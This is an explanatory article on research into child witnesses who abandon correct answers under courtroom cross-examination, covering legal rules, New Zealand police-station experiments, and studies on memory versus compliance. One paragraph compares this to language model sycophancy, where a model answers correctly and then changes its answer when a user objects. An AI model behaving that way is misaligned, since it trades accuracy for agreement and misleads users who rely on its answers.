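# Honest witnesses and language models that change correct answers when challenged

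## How do courts challenge a witness, and what can experiments add?

Cross-examination is when the opposing side in a trial questions a witness to test or discredit their testimony. It is central to adversarial legal systems, such as those of New Zealand, England and the United States, where each side presents its own evidence and may question the other's. Many lawyers regard it as the main way the truth emerges at trial, and believe it poses no problem for a witness who is telling the truth. Since the late 1980s, psychologists have tested that belief in experiments, many of them with children.

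*Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, reproduces the script of one challenge used in these experiments. An interviewer reminds a child of having said, in an earlier videotaped interview about a trip to a police station, that they got to try on handcuffs. After several more questions, the interviewer expresses disbelief and gives a reason, "I think someone just told you to say that." The interviewer then invites the child to agree that this is what really happened. Interviewers followed such scripts whether the child's first answer was right or wrong, and many children who had been right changed their answers. It is not obvious why, since the interviewer had given them no new information about the trip.

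A challenge is a question or remark of this kind, which implies that an earlier answer is wrong. A witness gives way by changing that answer after a challenge, whether or not it was correct.

### The stages of questioning

Questioning in an adversarial trial follows a set order. Under section 84 of New Zealand's *Evidence Act 2006*, a witness first gives evidence in chief, which psychologists usually call direct examination. The other parties may then cross-examine, and re-examination may follow on matters that arose in cross-examination. For children, a recorded police interview often replaces direct examination. In *Examining children in English High Courts with and without implementation of reforms*, Henderson, Andrews and Lamb studied 87 English trials for alleged sexual abuse of children, and in 84 of them the recorded interview supplied most of the direct examination. Prosecutors asked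 the child about the substance of the case in only 45 of the trials, and defence lawyers did so in all 87. Much of a child's live testimony may therefore be a response to the side that disputes the child's account.

The two sides also work under different rules. A leading question suggests the answer the questioner wants, as in "You never got into the front seat at any stage, did you?", which a lawyer asked a child in a New Zealand trial. Section 89 of the Evidence Act bars leading questions in direct examination and re-examination unless they concern introductory or undisputed matters, all other parties consent, or the judge allows them. No general bar applies in cross-examination, and Zajac and colleagues report that most questions there are leading. Legal manuals warn cross-examiners against open questions because a witness who can answer freely may say something that harms their case.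 Some also encourage lawyers to question the other side's witnesses indirectly, so that they cannot see where the questions are heading.

Children may not understand such questioning. In an experiment that Zajac and colleagues describe, Perry and co-workers showed children and adolescents a short video and then questioned them about it, either in simple language or in "lawyerese", with double negatives, multi-part questions and difficult words. More than 90% could tell whether they had understood a simple question. Among those who believed they had understood a question in lawyerese, only 54% were right. A changed answer in court could therefore result from misunderstanding as well as pressure, and the child may not know that they misunderstood.

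Lawyers challenging a child witness tend to attack either the child's competence as an observer or the child's honesty. Davies, Henderson and Seymour examined transcripts from 1990s sexual abuse cases in which 26 children gave evidence. In more than a third, the lawyer accused the child of mistaking the abuser's identity. In 65%, the lawyer suggested an ulterior motive, most often revenge on someone the child disliked. Lawyers may also argue that an allegation originated with parents or professionals who questioned the child suggestively. The handcuffs script is a small-scale version of that argument.

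### The duty to put one's case

Lawyers challenge witnesses both because it may work and because a rule can require it. In general, a party that wants the court to reject a witness's evidence on an important point must first challenge the witness on that point. The rule is usually called the rule in *Browne v Dunn*, after a libel action against a solicitor that reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in 1893. Counsel had asked the jury to disbelieve several witnesses without first suggesting to those witnesses that their evidence was untrue. Lord Herschell, the Lord Chancellor, held that a witness whose word is in doubt must have the chance to explain, and called this "essential to fair play and fair dealing with witnesses".

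The UK Supreme Court restated the rule for civil cases in *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023). Mr Griffiths had fallen ill on a package holiday in Turkey. The holiday company criticised his expert's report in its closing submissions without having cross-examined the expert, and the court held that Mr Griffiths had not had a fair trial. According to the judgment, the rule covers challenges to a witness's accuracy as well as honesty, and it protects the witness, the parties and the judge's ability to assess the evidence. It is also flexible, so a lawyer need not put every possible objection to the witness where this would be disproportionate.

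New Zealand has a similar statutory duty in both criminal and civil proceedings. Section 92 of the Evidence Act requires a party to cross-examine a witness on significant matters that are relevant and in dispute and that contradict the witness's evidence, if the witness could reasonably be expected to give admissible evidence about them. If a party fails to do so, the judge may allow the witness to be recalled, admit the contradictory evidence with a caution about its weight, or exclude it.

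This duty arises when the witness's evidence conflicts with the party's case, which can happen even when the witness is entirely right. Suppose a child truthfully describes an assault and the defendant denies it. If the defence is to argue that the assault never took place, its lawyer will ordinarily have to put this to the child, and will then be challenging a true account. The lawyer may have no way of knowing that it is true. Being challenged in court is therefore poor evidence that a witness is mistaken, since truthful and untruthful witnesses can both expect a challenge on any disputed point.

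The justification for the duty also rests on the assumption that witnesses can use the opportunity to explain. That is reasonable for an expert defending a written report, but only evidence can show whether it holds for a six-year-old facing a disbelieving adult.

### What happens in real trials

Zajac, Gross and Hayne (2003) examined New Zealand court transcripts of testimony from children aged 5 to 13 who had alleged sexual abuse. Zajac and colleagues report that the children seldom asked for clarification, often answered questions that were ambiguous or made no sense, and frequently went along with leading questions. During cross-examination, 75% changed at least one aspect of their testimony. Many made several changes, and some withdrew their allegations altogether. Many of the changes came just after a leading question that attacked the child's credibility. Zajac and Cannan (2009) found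 very similar results.

This style of questioning also occurs outside New Zealand. The paper *Intermediaries and cross examination resilience in children* cites transcript studies from Australia, England, New Zealand, Scotland and the United States, which all point to heavy use of closed, leading, repeated and complex questions.

Cross-examination practice has changed since the trials that supplied the questions for the first New Zealand experiments. In England, the main change was section 28 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, which lets vulnerable witnesses record their cross-examination before the trial. Courts in the pilot scheme had to hold a ground rules hearing before the cross-examination, at which the judge and the lawyers settled how long the questioning would last and what it could contain, and the judge might review the lawyer's draft questions. Under practice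 directions from 2015, English courts could also relax a lawyer's duty to challenge a young witness. They could restrict the lawyer from "putting his case" if the witness might misunderstand, become distressed or acquiesce to leading questions.

Henderson and colleagues compared 43 cases from the pilot with 44 in which cross-examination was not pre-recorded, all involving complainants aged 6 to 15. On average, suggestive questions, which convey the expected answer, made up 10% of defence lawyers' substantive questions in the pilot and 27% in the other cases. Both figures are well below the 42% to 57% that the researchers quote from studies in the United States, Scotland and New Zealand. The pilot was only a partial improvement, because closed questions that offered the child a choice, such as yes or no, largely replaced the suggestive ones.

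The cause of the difference is harder to establish. Judges in the pilot had volunteered and may have been unusually willing to restrain lawyers. Ground rules hearings were associated with fewer suggestive questions, but 43 of the 49 hearings in the sample took place in pilot cases, so the effect of the hearing is difficult to separate from that of the recording. The University of Oxford's *Is Pre-recorded Cross-examination (YJCEA 1999, s. 28) Achieving Best Evidence*, a study of how one pilot court handled intimidated complainants, gives some reason to doubt that recording alone is enough. Cross-examination in that court became slower and calmer, but the nature of the defence's questions did not materially change, and the court applied the associated safeguards inconsistently or considered them unnecessary.

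Vulnerable witnesses, including all those under 18, have been able to have their cross-examination recorded before trial in every Crown Court in England and Wales since November 2020. Adult complainants of sexual and modern slavery offences have had the same option since September 2022. A judge must approve each application. *Impact Evaluation of Pre-recorded Cross Examination for Vulnerable & Intimidated Witnesses* (Seaton, Christmas and Jones, 2025) found that these witnesses were cross-examined about 150 days earlier on average than they would have been at an ordinary trial, with no detectable effect on conviction rates. The Victims' Commissioner's *Written Submission to the Justice Select Committee* (2025) followed a parliamentary evidence session on the scheme that September.

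New Zealand has made comparable changes. Since December 2021, section 85 of the Evidence Act has required a judge to disallow any question the judge considers unfair, misleading, needlessly repetitive or too complicated for the witness, or to tell the witness that they need not answer it. The judge may consider the witness's age and the cumulative effect of the questioning. Since December 2022, complainants in sexual cases have also been able to record their cross-examination before trial. A judge may prevent this only if it would create a real risk to the fairness of the trial that nothing else could adequately reduce. The duty in section 92 still applies, whether the cross-examination is recorded beforehand or takes place in the courtroom.

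### What a staged event adds

None of these court studies can show whether a witness who changed an answer moved towards the truth or away from it. Suppose a child tells the police that a visitor came on a Saturday, then agrees under cross-examination that it was a Sunday. The child may have given up a correct answer, or the lawyer may have exposed an error, as cross-examination is meant to do. The transcript contains both answers but no independent way to tell which is right. The verdict helps little, because the jury had to reach it on the same conflicting evidence and can convict or acquit without settling every detail.

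Experimenters avoid this problem by arranging the event themselves, so they know what happened and can mark each answer as right or wrong both before and after the challenge. In 1988, Turtle and Wells published the first study of this kind to include children. 8-year-olds, 12-year-olds and adults watched a film of a simulated child abduction. The next day, each person answered ten direct-examination questions and ten cross-examination questions, and every age group was less accurate on the cross-examination questions. Turtle and Wells gave no details of their questions, however, so we cannot tell how closely they resembled a lawyer's. Later researchers in New Zealand addressed this by modelling their scripts on court transcripts, beginning with the study of a police station visit that included the handcuffs challenge.

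Experiments provide more certainty but are less realistic than a trial. For ethical reasons, the events children are asked about are usually pleasant or neutral, and Zajac and colleagues note that they held their interviews in a familiar room at the child's school and asked at most 40 questions. A real child witness may face hours of questioning, sometimes over more than one day. These differences could make the problem look smaller in experiments than it is in court. But the seriousness of a trial might make children more careful about changing an answer, and Zajac and colleagues concede that no experiment can adequately settle this. Experiments can show that truthful children change correct answers under courtroom-style questioning, but their percentages don't estimate how often this happens in court.

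Describing the results requires two rates. The abandonment rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after a challenge. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. Suppose a group of children gives 16 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, and an interviewer challenges all 20. If 4 of the correct answers become wrong, the abandonment rate is 25%. If 2 of the wrong answers become correct, the correction rate is 50%. The correction rate is twice the abandonment rate, but the children finish with 14 correct answers instead of 16 because they started with four times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

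The same two rates can describe a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and replies to what a user writes. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In one form, which closely resembles the behaviour of the children in the experiments, the model answers a question correctly and then changes its answer when the user objects.

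## What did New Zealand children do when their correct answers were challenged?

The handcuffs challenge comes from *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened*, a 2003 paper by the New Zealand psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne. They studied 46 children aged 5 or 6 to find out whether courtroom-style questioning makes a child's account more or less accurate, and how it affects accounts that contain errors an adult had planted.

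### The visit and the first interview

The children went on a surprise trip to a police station, where they toured the cells, posed for a mug shot, gave a thumbprint and saw a police car with its lights and siren on. According to *The Effects of Cross-Examination on Children's Reports* (Coburn, 2020), an interviewer met with half of them two weeks after the visit and again at four weeks, and falsely told them that they had tried on handcuffs and that a woman had come in to report the theft of her son's bicycle. The other half, the control group, received no false information.

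Cossins (2009) points out in *Cross Examination in Child Sexual Assault Trials* that the children given false information were in a similar position to a child who has been misled or coached before a trial. The false information also made the study a fair test of cross-examination, because the misled children were likely to make errors that a good questioner should be able to expose.

Six weeks after the visit, each child had a first interview that stood in for direct examination. The interviewer asked for everything the child could remember, then asked four yes-no questions. Two were about having a photo taken and seeing the police car, which had both happened. The other two were about the handcuffs and the stolen bicycle, and the right answer was no because those events hadn't happened. The interviewer recorded the session on video, as police often do with child witnesses.

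The next interview came eight months later, which Cossins gives as the average time in New Zealand between a child's first report and the trial. The children first watched their own recordings. A new interviewer then challenged all four of their answers. The children had just seen themselves give those answers, so it is very unlikely that they changed them because they had forgotten what they said.

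### Ten questions for each answer

The interviewer had a set of ten questions for each answer and asked them in a fixed order.

| Question | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the child to confirm the first answer | "You said in the video that you got your photo taken, didn't you?" |
| 2 to 7 | Lead or confuse the child, often on irrelevant points | "The handcuffs would have been pretty heavy, were they?" |
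| 8 | Question the child's certainty | "Are you sure that you got your photo taken?" |
| 9 | Express disbelief, give a reason and invite the child to agree | The interviewer suggests that someone told the child to say it |
| 10 | Ask a child who has not agreed to accept the reason as a possibility | "But that might be the case, don't you think?" |

Question 8 is an empty challenge, meaning one that gives neither a reason nor a different answer. Question 9 gives both. The interviewer had four possible reasons for disbelief, most of which Zajac and Hayne had taken from court transcripts. They based the rest on things adults often say when they doubt a child. Only children who held out at question 9 heard question 10. The interviewer spoke pleasantly throughout, gave no feedback, and went on to the next question if a child said nothing for a few seconds.

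The interviewer argued against every answer, right or wrong, with the same pressure. When a child correctly denied trying on handcuffs, the interviewer suggested that they had tried them on, and when a misled child said yes, the interviewer suggested that they had not. If accurate witnesses have little to fear from cross-examination, as many lawyers believe, the children should have held on to their correct answers more firmly than to their wrong ones.

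### Accuracy no better than guessing

Zajac and colleagues report that 85% of the children changed at least one of their four answers when challenged, and 33% changed all four. According to Coburn, the median number of changes was three. Children were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a wrong one, and the misled children made about as many changes as the others.

In the first interview, the misled children were less accurate than the control group. Their extra errors were almost all about the handcuffs and the bicycle, and they did as well as the control group on the things that really happened. After the challenges, the two groups no longer differed significantly, because the control group's accuracy had fallen while the misled children's had stayed near its earlier low level. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly from 50%, the score expected from random yes-or-no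 answers. The same was true when Zajac and Hayne looked only at the many children whose first answers had all been correct.

Groups of children who differed so much in accuracy at first could still end up equally accurate after being challenged. Let *a* be the share of a group's answers that are correct at first, and let *p* be the chance that a challenge changes an answer, whether right or wrong. The group's accuracy afterwards is *a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*. If *p* is one half, the result is one half whatever the value of *a*, so a listener who heard only the final answers could not tell a well-informed group from a misled one. The true rates may not have been exactly one half, because a sample of 46 children leaves considerable uncertainty.

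The children also differed widely in how often they changed their answers. A third changed all four, and 15% changed none. If each answer had changed independently, with a chance of about 76%, a third of the children would still have changed all four, but fewer than one in 100 would have kept them all. Some children apparently gave way almost every time and others not at all. In a later experiment, children whose teachers rated their self-esteem as low did particularly badly.

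Cossins considers these results highly consistent with the New Zealand court transcripts, in which about three quarters of child complainants changed some part of their testimony. The similar percentages are weaker support than they may seem, because a child in court had many more statements to change than the four statements in the experiment, and the lawyer had no reason to attack every one. Lawyers asked 2,935 questions in the 21 cross-examinations that Zajac, Gross and Hayne studied, or about 140 per child. The same kind of question did come before the changes in both the transcripts and the experiment.

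### Older children

Zajac and Hayne (2006), in *The negative effect of cross‐examination style questioning on children's accuracy*, repeated the procedure with 9- and 10-year-olds. These children changed fewer answers than the younger ones had, and they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers. Coburn adds that accuracy fell significantly among children who had received no false information and stayed about the same among those who had.

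The 43% is an abandonment rate, meaning the share of correct answers that the children changed. Zajac and Hayne refer in their abstract to "over 40% of their correct responses", and the later review by Zajac and colleagues also gives the 43% as a share of correct answers. Cossins writes that over 40% changed their correct responses, which could be read as a share of the children. In fact, 70% of the children changed at least one answer, right or wrong.

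Zajac and colleagues suggest several reasons for the improvement with age. Older children have better language skills and may find it easier to remember and report an event. They may also be more aware that adults can be deceptive in conversation, which would help them resist an interviewer who claims not to believe them. The 2006 experiment could not separate these explanations. It also compared the older children with a sample from an earlier study.

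### Was it the challenge or the second interview?

Neither experiment included children who were interviewed a second time without being challenged. This matters because children often change an answer when an adult simply repeats the question, perhaps because they assume their first answer was wrong. In *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall*, 136 children aged 5, 7 and 9 watched a 15-minute live presentation. A week later, an interviewer asked them 20 questions, three times each in the same session. The children kept to the same answer for only three quarters of the questions. Those who changed an answer usually did so the second time they were asked and then kept the new one.

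O'Neill and Zajac (2012) therefore included a group of children who answered the direct-examination questions again without being challenged. The children were 5 to 6 or 9 to 10 years old, and their two interviews were either one week or six months apart. According to Zajac and colleagues, accuracy fell in this group too, but it fell several times further among children questioned with the cross-examination script. They conclude that the typical style of cross-examination causes most, but not all, of the drop in accuracy.

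The 9- and 10-year-olds in the 2006 experiment would probably have changed some of the correct answers they dropped even without a challenge. The 43% fairly describes what the children did, but it somewhat overstates the effect of the challenges. O'Neill and Zajac's comparison is also imperfect, because the challenged children had up to 40 scripted questions to answer and the others had far fewer. The length of the interview could explain part of the difference.

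*The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016) provides further evidence that the style of questioning matters. In the experiment, 65 children aged 6 to 11 played three computer games with a parent, and half of the parents coached their child to lie about the games. Children who had told the truth became less accurate under cross-examination, whereas answers to neutral questions stayed consistent.

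Turtle and Wells's 1988 experiment, the forerunner of this research, also lacks a clear comparison, which is its main weakness. Overall, the 8-year-olds were accurate about a filmed abduction 41% of the time, the 12-year-olds 65% and the adults 61%. The difference between the youngest group and the rest was only marginally significant. All three groups did worse on the cross-examination questions, but without the wording we cannot tell whether those questions put the witnesses under pressure or just asked about details that were harder to remember. We also don't know whether the questions returned to anything the witnesses had already said, so we cannot calculate how often they abandoned correct answers.

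However, Turtle and Wells also examined how listeners used the children's testimony, which the police station experiments did not. They showed mock jurors recordings of the child witnesses and asked them to work out what had happened in the film. The jurors found cross-examination more helpful for this than direct examination, even though the children were less accurate under cross-examination. Listeners may learn from how a child responds to a challenge as well as from the answer itself.

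### Experiments in Australia and Canada

Fogliati and Bussey, psychologists in Australia, tested the effect with a better-matched comparison in *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports of neutral and transgressive events* (2014). Their staged event was a lesson on healthy eating. During the lesson, the woman giving it tore a poster she had described as special and said she hoped nobody would notice. An interviewer questioned the children, who were about 6 or 8 years old, immediately afterwards. A second interviewer then asked half of the children the same 21 questions again, and asked the others up to seven questions about each of three details, in an order much like that of the New Zealand script.

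Both groups therefore faced about the same number of questions and had almost no time to forget the lesson. Accuracy held steady among the children who answered the original questions again but fell among those who were challenged. In O'Neill and Zajac's study, the unchallenged children had become slightly less accurate, possibly because at least a week had passed between their interviews.

Children who faced these challenges were also no more likely to report the accident with the poster than children who answered the plain questions twice. Cross-examination seemed to discourage the older children from reporting it.

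*The effects of cross-examination on children's reports* (Fogliati, 2022), a doctoral thesis completed in 2014 and posted online in 2022, describes two further experiments. In one, with 149 children aged about 6 and 9, conventional cross-examination again made reports of neutral events less accurate and led uncoached children to take back true reports of wrongdoing. It also led some children who had been coached to lie to tell the truth. In the other, with 157 children aged 8 to 10, an alternative style of cross-examination preserved correct answers better than the conventional style. This suggests that a questioner can test a child's evidence with less damage to its accuracy.

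Fogliati and Bussey's Australian work is a valuable check on the New Zealand findings because it comes from a different laboratory. But their questions closely resembled the New Zealand ones, so their results are better evidence about that kind of questioning than about cross-examination in general.

All of these experiments asked children about a single event, whereas many child complainants describe repeated abuse. In an earlier study by Prior and co-workers, 75% of the child complainants interviewed reported abuse on more than one occasion. People who have experienced several similar events often remember what usually happened but confuse details from different occasions. A lawyer can exploit this by asking what the child was wearing on a particular day.

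Coburn tested the effect of repetition with 222 Canadian children, from kindergarten to grade 5. Some saw one magic show and others saw five similar ones. A week later, all the children had a first interview that followed recommended practice. In a second interview, half faced cross-examination and half answered the original questions again. A third interview imitated re-examination, and the interviewer encouraged all the children to answer as they remembered the show.

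In most of Coburn's analyses, the cross-examined children were less accurate in the second interview than those who had answered the original questions again. The third interview restored their accuracy about details that had varied predictably from show to show, but did not fully restore it about details that had departed from the pattern. When Coburn defined accuracy more broadly, the third interview helped children who had seen one show but not those who had seen five. Children who describe repeated abuse may therefore find it harder to recover from cross-examination than the single-event experiments suggest.

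Coburn then had 532 undergraduates rate recordings of the interviews, which she had matched for accuracy. The students rated the children who had seen five shows as less honest and less credible than those who had seen one. They also rated the cross-examined children as less susceptible to suggestive questions than the children who had answered the original questions twice. Undergraduates are not jurors, but the result suggests that cross-examined children may look more resistant to suggestion than they are.

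The finding that children gave up correct answers is more consistent across these experiments than the finding that they changed right and wrong answers equally often. The 9- and 10-year-olds in the 2006 experiment departed from the 2003 pattern, and so did a later group of 5- and 6-year-olds. Righarts and co-workers reported in 2015 that these younger children, who had also visited a police station, changed wrong answers more often than correct ones. The difference came entirely from questions about things that had not happened. The children's accuracy still fell during cross-examination, but it recovered a week later.

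### Could the experiments exaggerate the problem?

The police station results come from four yes-no questions per child, so one changed answer shifts a child's accuracy by 25 percentage points. A child who abandons a correct "yes" usually ends up with a wrong "no", whereas a child in court can also say that they can't remember, or change a minor detail while keeping to the main allegation. In answer to question 10, a child can also agree that something might be so without believing it. If such replies counted as changed answers, the percentages overstate how many children took back what they had said.

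The subject matter may also exaggerate the effect. Children have little reason to defend their answers about handcuffs and a police car, which were minor details of a pleasant outing. Zajac and colleagues note that people are more suggestible about peripheral details than about central ones. A child who says an adult assaulted them is describing the central event, and may understand that a lot depends on the answer.

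The experiments were probably milder than a trial in other ways too. Children questioned in a mock courtroom tend to be more anxious than children questioned in less formal surroundings, and less accurate when the questions are misleading or specific. In a real case, the accused may be present, and may have threatened the child or demanded secrecy. Many abused children also tell nobody for months or years, whereas the children in the experiments first described the event within weeks, and sometimes within days, which may have protected their memory of it.

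Cossins concludes that cross-examination probably produces similar inaccuracies in real trials, because the script came from real lawyers' questions and courtrooms are more intimidating than schools. This is a reasonable argument that the effect occurs in court, but it does not show how large the effect is there.

The interviewer's politeness may have made the effect larger or smaller. In most experiments on suggestibility, children make more errors on misleading questions when the interviewer is cold, speaks in a monotone and seldom makes eye contact, so a hostile lawyer might do more harm than a pleasant researcher. But lawyers and legal manuals often recommend a gentle manner with children to make them more likely to agree. If this works, the researchers were already using an effective courtroom technique. As of 2012, nobody had tested this by varying the interviewer's manner within the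 cross-examination script, possibly because of ethical limits on how aggressively a researcher can treat a child.

A fixed script also cannot respond to what a child says, whereas a lawyer can drop a line of questioning that is going badly or press harder on an uncertain answer. *Intermediaries and cross examination resilience in children* likewise notes that researchers typically asked the questions in earlier experiments.

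Crossman, Segovia and Miller tried to overcome this limitation by having experienced trial lawyers question 12 children without a script. The children, aged 3 to 5, had watched a harmless event, and an interviewer had then questioned them about it repeatedly and suggestively. The lawyers cross-examined them three months later. Many of the children who had come to believe something false gave accurate answers under cross-examination, but neither the increase in correct information nor the decrease in errors was statistically significant. Twelve children are too few to show whether lawyers do better than the script. The experiment also concentrated on false beliefs, so it offers little evidence about how often children who start out right would keep their answers when a lawyer challenges them.

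## Did the children forget, or did they only give way?

A child who abandons a correct answer under cross-examination may now remember the event differently, or may remember it as well as before and say something else. Price, Evans and Brubacher (2026), in *Children and the Justice System in Canada*, draw a similar distinction in general terms: people do not report everything they can remember, and some of what they report never happened to them. Psychologists call it compliance when someone outwardly goes along with a questioner while still remembering or believing otherwise.

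The distinction matters at trial. If a challenge alters a child's memory, everything the child says afterwards is suspect, and a later questioner may be unable to recover the correct answer. If the child is only complying, a later questioner may still get it.

These explanations also predict different answers in a later interview, when someone who has not expressed disbelief asks the original questions again. A child whose memory has changed should repeat the new answer, while a child who only gave way should return to the first one. A child who has forgotten the event and is guessing would give the first answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time.

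### The same questions a week later

Righarts, Jack, Hayne and Zajac ran this test in an experiment published in 2015. About 70 children aged 5 and 6 visited a police station and had their first interview 1 to 3 days later. A different interviewer then used the New Zealand script to challenge their answers to four yes-no questions, 1 to 3 days after the first interview for some children and 8 months after it for others. A week after the challenges, another interviewer asked the four questions again.

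Accuracy fell significantly under challenge at both delays. Coburn reports that 78% of the children changed at least one answer, and that the delay made no difference to the changes. By the last interview, accuracy had returned to about its initial level, and 78% of the changes (coincidentally the same figure) had disappeared.

If every changed answer had come from a changed memory, hardly any would have reverted, and if the children had all been guessing, about half would have. If the changed answers came from a mix of children who still remembered their first version and always went back to it and children who were guessing, 56% must have come from those who remembered. Half of the other 44% would revert by luck, which brings the total to the 78% that reverted. This calculation is rough, since children who guess may favour yes or no, but it suggests that forgetting was at most part of the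 explanation.

The 78% covers changes in both directions. Most of the children's first answers were right, so most of the answers they went back to were probably right too. But some children may have gone back to mistakes that the challenge had corrected. A child who complies with a correct suggestion hasn't necessarily remembered anything new. Zajac and colleagues warn that these corrections may not last, citing the small experiment in which trial lawyers questioned children without a script.

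### What else could explain the recovery?

The last interviewer had gone with the children to the police station but had not interviewed them before. According to Coburn, she told the children that she knew what had really happened and asked them just to tell the truth. This was meant to get them to report what they remembered instead of what they thought an adult expected. Zajac and colleagues acknowledge that her presence at the event, or the challenger's absence from the last interview, may have influenced the answers.

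Her presence at the event matters because children tend to assume that adults know more than they do. A child might have given way because the disbelieving interviewer seemed to know something about the trip. That child would have doubted the first answer for a while, rather than just complying. Meeting an adult who had been there could then have removed the doubt, or made the child more careful because the adult would notice a mistake. In either case the child would return to the first answer, just as a child who had only been complying would.

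The challenger's absence matters less for the conclusion about memory, because the experiment was meant to show what children would say once the pressure had gone. But it does limit how far the result applies to courts. In re-examination, a child answers the prosecutor's questions soon after the challenge, while the defence lawyer is still taking part in the trial. A child who remembers the correct answer might not return to it under those conditions. Zajac and colleagues add that re-examination does not always take place, even after a child has withdrawn an allegation.

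Confusion could also change a child's answers temporarily. The New Zealand script contained leading, ambiguous and complicated questions, whereas the last interviewer asked four plain ones. A child who had misunderstood the challenger, or had agreed only that the challenger's version might be true, would probably do better with the plain questions. The recovery is therefore stronger evidence against a lasting change in memory than for compliance.

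Repeating the questions does not seem to explain why the children changed their answers again. On a yes-no question, a child who switched under challenge and switched again a week later would return to the first answer without remembering anything. But children who switched whenever a question was repeated should also have switched the answers they had kept under challenge. Their final answers would then have differed a good deal from their first ones, but the two sets were very similar.

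The children might also have remembered their first interview better than the trip itself. If Righarts and co-workers followed the 2003 procedure and showed the children the recording just before challenging them, the eight-month group had a recent reminder of what they had said. Their recovery would then be weaker evidence that a young child's memory of an event lasts eight months without a reminder.

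In Coburn's magic show experiment, a later interview only partly restored the children's accuracy, so some effects of cross-examination can outlast the questioning. Accuracy may be unusually easy to restore when children are asked four yes-no questions about a trip to a police station.

### Does a longer delay make children give way more?

Children can give way without having forgotten much. In Fogliati and Bussey's Australian experiment, children became less accurate when challenged on the same day as the lesson they were describing. If forgetting were the main cause, children should do much better when challenged soon after the event, but those whom Righarts and co-workers challenged within days did no better than those who waited eight months.

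Forgetting may still contribute. In O'Neill and Zajac's 2012 experiment, a delay of six months instead of one week particularly affected the 5- and 6-year-olds. Zajac and colleagues report that longer delays went with lower accuracy in two of the three cross-examination experiments that varied the delay, all except the 2015 experiment.

These findings are compatible with compliance. A child whose memory has faded has less reason to contradict a confident adult, even if the memory has not changed to match the adult's suggestion. The same child might defend a fresh memory and give way on an old one because they feel less sure of it, so an effect of delay does not show that the challenge damaged the memory.

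In 2014, Jack and Zajac tested a narrower form of forgetting, in which people change their answers because they cannot recall what they said before. In the experiment, as Coburn describes it, participants ranging from 9-year-olds to adults watched a short film of a non-violent crime. They were interviewed 45 minutes later and again about eight months after that. Half listened to a recording of their first interview before the second. This reduced changes when the interviewer simply repeated a question, but not when the interviewer challenged the answer.

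The comparison is less conclusive than it looks because every challenge began by restating the person's earlier answer, which reminded even those who had not heard the recording. Jack and Zajac also checked whether people who had initially recalled more in their own words were more accurate under challenge. The amount recalled explained only 3.3% of the variation in accuracy beyond what age and vocabulary explained. This suggests that memory was not the main cause, although how much a person says about a film is an imperfect measure of how well they remember the disputed details.

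### Which children are most likely to give way?

In 2009, Zajac, Jury and O'Neill looked for the cause differently, by asking what kinds of children did worst. Teachers rated the self-esteem, self-confidence and assertiveness of 5- and 6-year-olds who went through the cross-examination procedure. Nearly all the children became less accurate, but those with low ratings did particularly badly.

Unassertive children have no obvious reason to remember a police station less well than other children do, but they may find it harder to tell an adult that the adult is wrong. In preliminary work that supports this interpretation, O'Neill, Jury and Zajac found that differences in IQ, memory and language ability, within the normal range, had little to do with how children responded to cross-examination questions.

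The ratings don't settle whether the children forgot or only gave way, because a correlation does not show that low self-esteem caused them to give way. A child with little self-confidence may also doubt their own memory and sincerely conclude that the adult is right. A test of general memory also doesn't measure how strongly a child remembers a particular trip.

Resisting a suggestion may take self-control as well as memory. Agreeing with an adult can be a child's first impulse, and the child has to hold it back long enough to compare the suggestion with what they remember. Price and colleagues report that the skills behind this self-control develop into early adulthood and can influence whether a child resists such suggestions. These skills are often delayed or weaker in maltreated children. Zajac and colleagues also point out that abused children tend to score low on measures of self-esteem,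 self-confidence and assertiveness. The children most likely to testify about abuse may therefore be among the most likely to give way.

### Can practice help children keep their correct answers?

A more direct test of the cause is to change how children handle a challenge without affecting their memory of the event. In a study published in 2013, Righarts, O'Neill and Zajac gave children aged 5 to 10 about 20 minutes of practice at answering questions like those in a cross-examination, with feedback on their answers. The practice questions were about an unrelated topic, so they could not refresh the children's memory of the event.

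The Otago Daily Times' *Child witnesses to benefit from study* describes the programme Righarts developed. The children watched a video, answered complicated questions about it, and learned that they were allowed to say they did not understand a question or did not know the answer. Righarts spent three years testing and refining the programme with more than 360 schoolchildren. She attributed the problem to children's wish to please adults, which leads them to guess the expected answer when they do not know or do not understand.

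Children who had practised changed fewer answers during cross-examination than those who had not, and their answers were more accurate. They abandoned a smaller share of their correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they changed was no smaller. Zajac and colleagues note that the practice emphasised accuracy, not resistance. If it had only made the children stubborn, they should have held on to their mistakes as well. This suggests that when an answer was right, many of them had a memory they could rely on but needed help to act on it.

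Warning children that cross-examination would be difficult was not enough to protect them. This suggests that surprise is not the only reason children give way. They may expect an adult to dispute their answers and still not know how to respond.

Researchers in New Zealand later tested whether practice helped only when children heard the same kinds of challenge twice. They first interviewed 132 children aged 6 to 11 1 to 2 days after a staged event, then cross-examined them 6 to 8 weeks later. Some of the children practised one week before the cross-examination. Half of this group then faced the challenges they had practised with, and the other half faced entirely different ones. Both halves did better than children who had not practised, so they had apparently learned something more general than how to answer a particular question.

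Teachers also rated the self-esteem and self-confidence of 88 of these children. Low ratings again went with poor performance, but practice was no less effective for these children. This suggests that even unconfident children, who are at greatest risk, can learn to handle a challenge better.

It is harder to say which part of the practice works. The programme taught children to admit confusion as well as to withstand disbelief, so some of the improvement may have come from fewer misunderstandings. *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* examined a different kind of interview. Children were 59% accurate under suggestive questioning and 85% accurate under proper questioning. Those who corrected the interviewer were more accurate under suggestive questioning, even after controlling for differences in development. Children who responded without giving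 a substantive answer tended to be less accurate. Being willing to correct an adult may therefore protect a child better than being willing to say "I don't know".

Children who had practised still made changes that lowered their accuracy, and a follow-up by O'Neill and Zajac confirmed that the benefit of practice shrinks as more time passes before the cross-examination. The remaining errors may come from weak memories, from questions that no child could follow, or from pressure that 20 minutes of practice cannot overcome.

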